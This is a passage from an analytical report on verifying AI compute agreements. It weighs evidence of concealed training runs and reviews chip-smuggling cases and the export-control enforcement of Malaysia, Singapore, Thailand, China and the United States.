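A company might also attract suspicion by releasing a model that performs better than its declared compute would suggest. For example, it might declare $5\times10^{24}$ FLOP for a model that matches rivals released the same month, all of which took $2\times10^{25}$. Either the company needed only a quarter of the compute its rivals used, or it left most of the run out of its declaration. Scher includes tests for unexplained capability gains in his list of 28 possible verification methods.

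Better algorithms could explain the difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fourfold advantage would put the company 15 months ahead of its rivals. The lead would be two years if the annual factor were two, and ten months if it were five. Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which an average rate doesn't show. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A company with one good unpublished idea could therefore match its rivals' performance with a quarter of the compute.

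Measurements of these gains also depend on the size of the run, since Scher cites work showing that several of the most important improvements bring different benefits in small and large runs. He also reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents. A company could lawfully discover how to save compute without doing a run large enough to report.

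Distillation can also make a model much better than its declared compute suggests, without any false reporting. The developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the Commission's guidelines let the developer leave out the compute that went into the older model.

If 30 percent of developers hiding a run would release a surprisingly good model, and 15 percent of honest developers would, the likelihood ratio is 2. A ratio that low may justify asking for the training logs, but not much more. The absence of such a release is even weaker evidence of innocence, because a government that has trained a model in secret may well keep it secret.

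### Honest reasons for a missing report

Estimates made before a run can be wrong. The Commission lets developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. Suppose a company plans to use 10,000 H100s for 24 days at 40 percent utilisation. It expects $8.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP and doesn't notify the Commission. Its engineers then raise utilisation to 50 percent, which brings the total to $1.04\times10^{25}$. The estimate was within the permitted error, but the company still had to notify once it realised it would cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should document their assumptions, so inspectors can ask for the original estimate and check when the company wrote it.

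The company and the regulator may disagree about what counts as part of a single run. Under the guidelines, the total includes compute used for initial training, later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including any data the developer throws away. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. A company that uses $7\times10^{24}$ FLOP on initial training, $2\times10^{24}$ on fine-tuning and $2\times10^{24}$ on synthetic data has used $1.1\times10^{25}$ in total, which is over the threshold. If it forgets to count the synthetic data, it will think it used only $9\times10^{24}$. The MIRI draft sets separate limits for initial training and for later changes to existing models, so a company that operated under both sets of rules would have to keep two counts.

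A training run may also span several data centres with different owners. If three data centres each perform $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP of the same run, none crosses the threshold on its own, and each owner may assume that someone else is adding up the total. Only the developer's records would show that the three jobs were parts of one run.

Finally, the developer may never have told its government about the run. European law avoids this problem because companies notify the Commission directly, but under an international agreement the state would have to report the run. A ministry without the power to demand information might first learn of a run from the press. South Korea said that its government had similarly not been told about the country's laser experiments.

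### One state, two explanations

A hypothetical agreement requires states to report every training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP before it starts. An engineer who has left a company in one member state tells inspectors that the company trained a model for 40 days on 10,000 H100s in a declared data centre. The state's ministry never reported the run. By the earlier arithmetic, it took about $1.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, too far above the threshold for a 30 percent estimating error to explain the missing report. The ministry says it knew nothing about the run. In the first version of this case, the ministry is telling the truth and is a weak regulator. In the second, it agreed with the company to hide the run.

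Inspectors first ask for the scheduler log, which lists the jobs that ran on each chip. The weak ministry doesn't know who keeps it and takes three weeks to find out, as it does for the four other data centres inspectors ask about. When another member lends it an engineer, the logs arrive, including the one for the 40 days. The concealing ministry delivers the other four logs in two days but says the one for the 40 days contains trade secrets. It still refuses when inspectors offer managed access, with the code and customers' names covered. The log would settle most of the matter, but if inspectors can't get it, they should ask the electricity supplier for hourly readings, which the company can't edit. The readings could confirm that the chips were busy for 40 days, but not that they were training a model.

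Next, inspectors use logs to recalculate ten runs that the state did report. In the weak state, four reports were too high and six too low, and one company had reported a run that never reached the threshold. In the concealing state, nine of the ten were too low. If errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, nine or more low reports would occur only about once in 93 tries. The company has also carried out five other runs, all of which it estimated at just under $10^{25}$ FLOP. These estimates are suspicious, though a company may lawfully plan its runs to stay below the threshold. Inspectors therefore need the dated estimates from before each run and the logs from afterwards. If the logged totals are also just under $10^{25}$, the company followed the rules. If they are $1.3\times10^{25}$ every time, its estimates were probably false.

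The third test is whether anyone hid the run with unusual skill. In the first version, the company advertised for engineers, entered the job in the scheduler under the model's name and announced the finished model to the press. It assumed that its landlord would tell the ministry. In the second version, the work is logged under 30 small customers that don't exist. Somebody kept their invoices and tax numbers consistent for 40 days, which takes more administrative skill than the ministry shows in its own inaccurate list of data centres. Bank records and the company register would show who paid. They could also help establish whether the state was involved, since a company can invent customers by itself but needs an official, or a bribe, to obtain 30 genuine tax numbers for them.

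For the clustering test, inspectors need a list of runs that doesn't depend on tips. They ask every large data centre for its biggest jobs of the year, and find 14 runs above the threshold. The weak ministry failed to report five, including a weather model, two translation systems and a model for designing drugs. The concealing ministry reported all but the two largest, both of which were for the army. If it had lost two reports at random, the chance of losing exactly those would be 1 in 91. However, the ministry may have no authority over military contracts, so inspectors should ask to see the law that sets out its powers and find out whether it reported less valuable runs for the army. If it did, a lack of authority doesn't explain the two missing reports.

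Starting from a 20 percent probability of concealment, the inspectors might weigh the evidence like this:

| Test | Weak regulator: likelihood ratio | Probability of concealment | Concealment: likelihood ratio | Probability of concealment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstruction | 0.5 | 11 percent | 3 | 43 percent |
| Errors that favour the violator | 0.5 | 6 percent | 3 | 69 percent |
| Unusual skill | 0.5 | 3 percent | 4 | 90 percent |
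| Clustering | 0.5 | 1.5 percent | 2 | 95 percent |

These weights are invented, and no real treaty case exists to calibrate them. Small errors in the weights compound quickly. If every ratio in the second version is twice as high as it should be, the correct probability is 53 percent instead of 95. If every ratio in the first version is half what it should be, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation and the probability stays at 20 percent. Military secrecy could also explain several of the patterns in the second version, which would make 95 percent too high.

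Trial inspections could provide some of the missing figures. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed checks. If willing companies took part, inspectors could measure how often an honest company loses its logs or misjudges the size of a run. Notifications to the European Commission could show how often companies report late. Inspectors would learn more about companies than about governments from both sources, and neither would show how a government behaves when it has decided to hide a run.

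## Leaky chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, but large numbers seem to have arrived without one. American investigators suspect server makers, brokers and cloud companies, and Washington has threatened to penalise governments that ignore violations. No government has yet had to explain an unreported training run, so these cases are the closest existing test of the four signatures on real hardware.

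### Who owes what

American export rules bind the company that exports a controlled chip and anyone who later re-exports it, but not the governments of the countries where they do business. If a dealer in Kuala Lumpur ships an Nvidia server to Shanghai without a licence, he breaks American law but the Malaysian government doesn't. China never agreed to the rules, and according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. A banned chip in a Shanghai data centre is therefore good evidence that someone broke American law, but not that China or any country on the route broke a promise.

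Governments along a smuggling route can still choose to help enforce the controls. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, Singapore's home affairs ministry says it does not enforce unilateral American export controls, though it prosecutes fraud and breaches of Singaporean law. Malaysia has gone further. Since July 2025 it has required its own permit for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance American AI chips. Smugglers there now break Malaysian law as well, so it is fair to ask whether Malaysia could enforce that law and whether it tries.

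Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in foreign data centres. American regulators appeared to allow this until November 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule against both chip smuggling and chip rental. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule took effect on 19 November and has a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

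The rule restricts renting by requiring a licence when an exporter knows that a foreign data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined peak speed. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other states under American arms embargoes. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), 758 H100s would exceed it. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size would take a little over a year to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the limit covers sites much too small to train a leading model quickly. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

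BIS also maintains that some of this renting was illegal all along, because it reads a 2023 control as covering data centres whose main user is a Chinese company. According to the National Law Review article, this is likely to surprise many companies in the region, since BIS had not enforced the control that way. But a majority test was somewhat familiar, since Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A company that openly rented out compute in 2025 may have broken the law as BIS now reads it, but its conduct is not evidence of concealment.

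The rule also warns governments that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond with import restrictions, further chip licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. To apply this fairly, the department will have to distinguish countries that tolerate evasion from those that are unable to stop it. Its criteria for granting licences at least keep the two apart. According to a separate summary in the National Law Review, officials will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A government that answers every American request but has a weak customs service would do well on coordination and badly on effectiveness.

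### How much compute has leaked

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the trade. For the diversion estimate, it added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

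Epoch made its resale estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, its ranges were 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. These ranges imply medians of about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Epoch thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which would bring the year's total to 146,000. Across both years, counting each newer chip as more than one H100, this method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

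Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators have found. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. The total then depends on how much else got through unnoticed:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---:|---:|
| 80 percent | 190,000 |
| 60 percent | 250,000 |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
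| 10 percent | 1.5 million |

Epoch's median is about 25 percent. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note gives 10 to 60. Over the wider range, the highest total is eight times the lowest. Epoch's range for the accuracy of the allegations, 61 to 94 percent, changes the total by a factor of only 1.5.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25 and 33 percent of offences, respectively, are detected. It reasons that catching a smuggler also reveals his earlier deals, so investigators should learn of more deals than they intercept. That seems sensible, but it doesn't narrow the range of plausible detection rates much.

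The agreement between the two methods is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some cases and both rely heavily on the same few press investigations. Epoch also borrowed part of its resale model from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose figures were the starting point for another published estimate, of 452,000, so that estimate is not independent confirmation either.

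A low detection rate could mean that smugglers hid their shipments well or that hardly anyone was looking. We have to examine particular cases to tell which. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of the compute on Epoch's list of allegations, though no court has yet ruled on either.

### A buyer with nowhere to put the servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers made by Supermicro, a California company. The three were a co-founder who sat on its board, the manager of its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the charges, which remain allegations.

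Prosecutors say the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 claimed to be the end user, but its shippers allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch estimates that the whole purchase included about 80,000 chips. The indictment, as Epoch quotes it, alleges that most of the servers went to China, so $2.5 billion is an upper limit on the diversion.

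The simplest evidence against Company-1 is that it allegedly lacked the data centre capacity for the chips it bought. If 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, 80,000 chips need at least 80 megawatts. Even a disorganised buyer would know whether it had a data centre that large. According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had one.

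Supermicro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased, so they held up shipments and began audits. Prosecutors say the defendants then found a "friendly" auditor, controlled access to the warehouses and filled them with thousands of non-working replica servers. In December 2025 the Commerce Department made an end-use check, a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said. Surveillance cameras filmed the broker and an associate before the visit, allegedly peeling off serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas.

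If prosecutors can prove this, two of the signatures are about as strong as they could be. Poor record-keeping can't explain the replica servers, and the false leases and end-user papers all favoured the people who wrote them. The skill involved was more modest, because although the deception took planning and money, a checker who asked to have one server switched on might have exposed it.

The choice of chips adds little evidence, because smugglers had a commercial reason to prefer the best ones. About half the chips in Epoch's estimate for this case are B200s, which were among Nvidia's most powerful at the time. Epoch also lists a broker who resold $180 million of chips for $230 million, and another who resold about $50 million of chips for $103 million. On $510 million of servers, markups like these would bring in $140 million to $540 million before expenses.

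The evidence of concealment by the three defendants and Company-1 is therefore strong, subject to trial. The evidence against Supermicro is much weaker. The company pointed out that prosecutors had charged neither it nor its chief executive (Fortune, 2026). The chief executive said the defendants had deceived the company, and the holds and audits fit that account, but one of the defendants sat on its board. Supermicro's independent directors opened an investigation, which may show whether anyone else knew. Nothing in the charges suggests that a government was involved.

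### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that installed Nvidia hardware in Malaysian data centres. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. The other 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, are unaccounted for.

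A few clerical errors could not account for that many, but there are possible explanations besides smuggling. Nvidia's figure covers servers that Megaspeed owned, so it would leave out any that Megaspeed had lawfully sold to another operator in the region. Some equipment may have been in storage or on its way to a site. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China.

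The Information, a technology news site, made the much larger claim that a network including Megaspeed and its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, had helped move around 240,000 chips to China. Reuters could not verify this. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed had a web of owners who may have ties to China. Opaque ownership would make concealment easier, but companies also use it for tax or privacy reasons.

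A Department of Justice statement (2026) gives the American government's account of the case. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation, but Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announces no charges.

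There is no public sign that Megaspeed obstructed the June check, which counts somewhat in its favour, though a company that had already moved its chips abroad would have little to lose by cooperating. Nobody has described any unusually skilful hiding either. The missing chips seem to be mostly of the newest type, but we can't tell whether those were more likely to go missing without knowing the mix of chips Megaspeed bought. If they were, the commercial motive would be the same as in the Supermicro case.

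Megaspeed has begun an internal investigation, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, citing an AFP report, says Nvidia told The Information that it has seen no evidence of smuggling and considers such claims "far-fetched". That position is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, unless the decision was a precaution. Legal 500 notes that the government's statement gives no reason for the decision.

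The shortfall is moderate evidence that Megaspeed moved or sold chips without accounting for them, but weak evidence that it sent them to China. Serial numbers could settle much of this. In November 2026 a rack of 72 banned Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and its maker, Gigabyte, used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer who had received it as a sample in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte did not name the customer, but said it had obtained the necessary export permits and a promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations, and had asked the customer to explain. Investigators with a list of Megaspeed's 136,000 serial numbers could trace any chip they found in the same way.

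### A gap in the trade records

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. The comparison uses mirror statistics, the method Fisman and Wei used to study tax evasion.

Some honest causes are too small to explain the difference. Freight and insurance, for example, could explain it only if they cost more than five times as much as the servers. Other honest causes could be large. Supermicro opened a plant in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that began shipping at the end of 2024 and can make up to 5,000 racks of servers a month, according to TrendForce (2025). If some of its ordinary, legal servers travelled to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia may have recorded them as exports to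 those places while China recorded them as Malaysian goods. This would produce a gap in the same direction as the one Epoch found.

Smuggling could produce the same gap. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers declared as electric components. If that shipment had got through, Malaysia's figures would not have counted it as a server export. The Chinese importer would have had less reason to lie, because reselling the chips in China was legal. But if Chinese customs recorded where a server was made rather than where it was last loaded, an honest entry for a smuggled American or Taiwanese server would not have mentioned Malaysia.

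Before July 2025, exporters needed no Malaysian permit, so they had less reason to deceive Malaysian customs, though they might still have wanted to avoid leaving records that American investigators could find. If the gap widened sharply after the permit rule began, that would suggest evasion. Analysts could also add Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong and see how much of the gap disappears. As a control, they could look for a similar gap in unrestricted products that travel the same routes, such as laptops.

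Until someone makes these comparisons, the gap is moderate evidence that restricted servers passed through Malaysia unrecorded. It provides almost no evidence about the Malaysian government's intentions, because smugglers would leave the same gap whether officials were helping them or had never noticed them.

C4ADS found more specific but much smaller traces. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Some of these might be innocent, because chips often travel for testing. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that Vietnam's testing facilities are a good excuse for sending chips there. Some of the declarations gave suspiciously round values and left out the weight, which is harder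 to explain.

### Judging the governments

The evidence against the firms doesn't implicate the states where they operate. For each government, the table gives the explanation that best fits the public record as of early December 2026, and something that could change that assessment.

| Government | Most likely explanation | Strength of the evidence | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
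| Malaysia | Weak enforcement, with some toleration | Moderate | It receives a list of importers and does nothing with it |
| Singapore | Limited legal duties, which it enforces | Moderate | It drops the Megaspeed case without explanation |
| Thailand | No verdict | Very little evidence | Records showing what Thai officials knew about particular shipments |
| China | Toleration of a trade that is legal there | Fairly strong for toleration, weak for state direction | Orders from officials to smugglers |
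| United States | Too few checks, and a deliberate choice to allow renting | Strong on renting, moderate on checks | An explanation of the delay in acting against Megaspeed |

#### Malaysia

Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force in March 2025 after the United States asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). The permit rule followed in July. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 72 servers worth $12.9 million, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October, officers at the same airport seized the 30 servers that had been declared as components. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts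 and called in a Malaysian firm to assist the investigation.

A government directing the smuggling would have little reason to seize its own shipments, though one that merely tolerated it might stage an occasional raid to placate Washington. Suppose 70 percent of governments with weak customs services would make and announce seizures like these, compared with 35 percent of those deliberately protecting smugglers. The likelihood ratio for protection is then 0.5, which lowers a prior probability of protection of 20 percent to 11 percent.

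The two seizures were worth about $25 million, less than 1 percent of the gap in the earlier trade figures. This suggests that the service acts on what it finds but doesn't find much. To rule out leniency, we would need to know whether the resulting cases reach court or stop with a minister.

Malaysia's ministers have been less consistent than its customs officers. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, according to The Straits Times, his ministry said it had cleared nobody and was checking whether imported chips had left the country. It later promised an independent review under Malaysian law (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Three days is too short to tell whether the ministry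 was correcting a careless remark or reacting to pressure after trying to close the matter.

On 1 December, Johari admitted to Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of buyers and urged Nvidia to share its customer records. The statement supports the capacity explanation, because officials cannot track equipment they don't know exists.

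But the government had by then been promising closer oversight for 20 months. Malaysia requires no import licence for AI chips and does not make data centres say who uses them. It could have changed both rules without American help, so choosing not to ask for this information is a mild form of toleration. It also had a commercial reason to leave the rules alone, since people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers.

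The Rakyat Post says that the government admits to having no specific law against re-exporting chips. This seems to conflict with the permit rule, under which customs officers have been seizing servers. The Shanghai rack reached Malaysia in late 2025, after the rule took effect, so its re-export should have required a permit. Malaysian officials could check whether anyone applied for one. If someone did, they can find out what he declared and who approved the application. If nobody did, the case looks like ordinary smuggling, and they can question the customer.

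When a host says that it lacks the means to comply, inspectors can supply them and see whether it complies. The United States can now do this with Malaysia by providing the list of importers, which would remove Malaysia's best excuse, that it lacks information. If information was all it lacked, Malaysia should then register the buyers, visit their sites and ask about missing equipment.

#### Singapore and Thailand

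Singapore has investigated more than American law required. According to Fortune (2025), in early 2025 it charged people with misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment, and asked Malaysia and the United States where the servers had gone after leaving Singapore for Malaysia. By November 2026, Singapore had charged four individuals and four companies in such cases. Its officials joined the American check at Megaspeed and are still investigating the company.

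The two governments disagree about how well they worked together. Singapore said on 12 November 2026 that it had received only limited information or assistance from its American counterparts in the 2025 investigation. American officials present the joint visit as part of a successful inquiry. Both accounts may be accurate, because prosecutors preparing a criminal case often share little. Either way, a government hiding smuggling would be unlikely to complain publicly that it had received too little evidence.

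Singapore has announced that it will not enforce unilateral American controls, so its refusal is not a sign of incapacity or concealment. The policy also limits what Singapore will find, because police looking for fraud start with a supplier who was deceived. If the supplier knows where the servers are going, there may be no complaint to prompt an investigation.

Thailand is on the American list of five countries, and AFP reports that Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in Thai data centres. Renting out those chips was not clearly illegal before November 2026. Prosecutors say only that Company-1 is in Southeast Asia, so their published account doesn't show what the Thai government knew. There is no public record of Thailand obstructing a check or falsifying a declaration, which may mean that it behaved well or that nobody looked closely. Its inclusion in the American rule reflects a judgement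 about risk, not a finding about its conduct.

#### China

China has made little effort to hide the trade. Epoch recounts that in 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers offering restricted chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Chinese customs recorded the larger of the two figures for trade with Malaysia. C4ADS found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

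Those purchases are the best evidence of strategic clustering, because most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. But 56 chips are a tiny share of the trade, and C4ADS searched records in which public institutions naturally appear. We would need to know what private companies bought to say whether military buyers received an unusual share.

A Chinese refusal to admit American inspectors would not be informative either. China has no duty to help enforce rules it regards as hostile, so even a government with nothing to hide would have a reason to turn the inspectors away.

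There is better evidence that officials tolerate the trade. They almost certainly knew about dealers whom foreign reporters found online. They could probably also have shut these dealers down, since China has restricted even legal purchases of American chips. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's less powerful H20 to resume in July 2025, China limited purchases to encourage domestic chipmakers. Tom's Hardware cites several reports that the authorities nevertheless tolerate unofficial imports of better chips.

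Officials may value the computing power and see no reason to enforce a rival's law. They would then be tolerating the smuggling without breaching any obligation. To show that the Chinese state directed it, investigators would need evidence of instructions, state money or help that no private broker could obtain. American intelligence memos reportedly alleged that China's security ministry had recruited Megaspeed's former chief executive. US officials disagreed about the evidence, and the attorney general said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely groundless". Even if true, the allegations would not show that the 50,000 missing processors went to China.

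The same conduct would mean something different under a treaty. If China had agreed to register every advanced chip on its territory, a dealer selling unregistered chips online would be evidence that China was tolerating a breach.

#### The United States

Washington has had trouble enforcing its own rules, even as it asks whether other governments are able and willing to enforce them. A member of Congress said in early 2026 that the United States had 11 officers to carry out end-use checks abroad. At 100 visits each per year, they could make 1,100 visits, and they have to check many goods besides chips. In the Supermicro case, the Commerce Department visited in December 2025, about seven months after the largest alleged shipments. By then the real servers were allegedly gone and the dummies had already been through an audit.

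A lack of officers doesn't fully explain the weak enforcement. The Commerce Department suspected Megaspeed in 2024 but waited until May 2025 to ask Nvidia for its records, though this required no travel. It blacklisted several Megaspeed affiliates only in November 2026, after the case had become a scandal. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated security warnings. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the New York Times also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China.

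In defense of their record, the Commerce and Justice departments credit Lutnick's department with the Megaspeed investigation. They say that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six smuggling cases under the Trump administration and that penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. Keeping quiet about a suspect while prosecutors build a case may be a reasonable excuse for delay, but it is a weaker one after June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, because Megaspeed then knew that it was under suspicion.

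Allowing Chinese companies to rent chips was more clearly a choice. Officials knew about the renting, and in 2025 BIS withdrew an earlier set of controls without replacing them. BIS says that a data centre used mainly by a Chinese company has been breaking the rules since 2023. If so, BIS tolerated those breaches for three years; if not, the renting was lawful until November 2026. Either way, American officials did not conceal their inaction, and foreign companies could reasonably take it as permission.

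Under the new rule, the same agency will also have to process licences for five more countries, read the monthly reports and decide whether data centres know who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which may mean the White House wanted stricter controls than BIS did. If smuggling continues, Congress could find out how far staffing is to blame by paying for more officers and counting how many suspicious shipments they investigate and how many of those cases end in a penalty.
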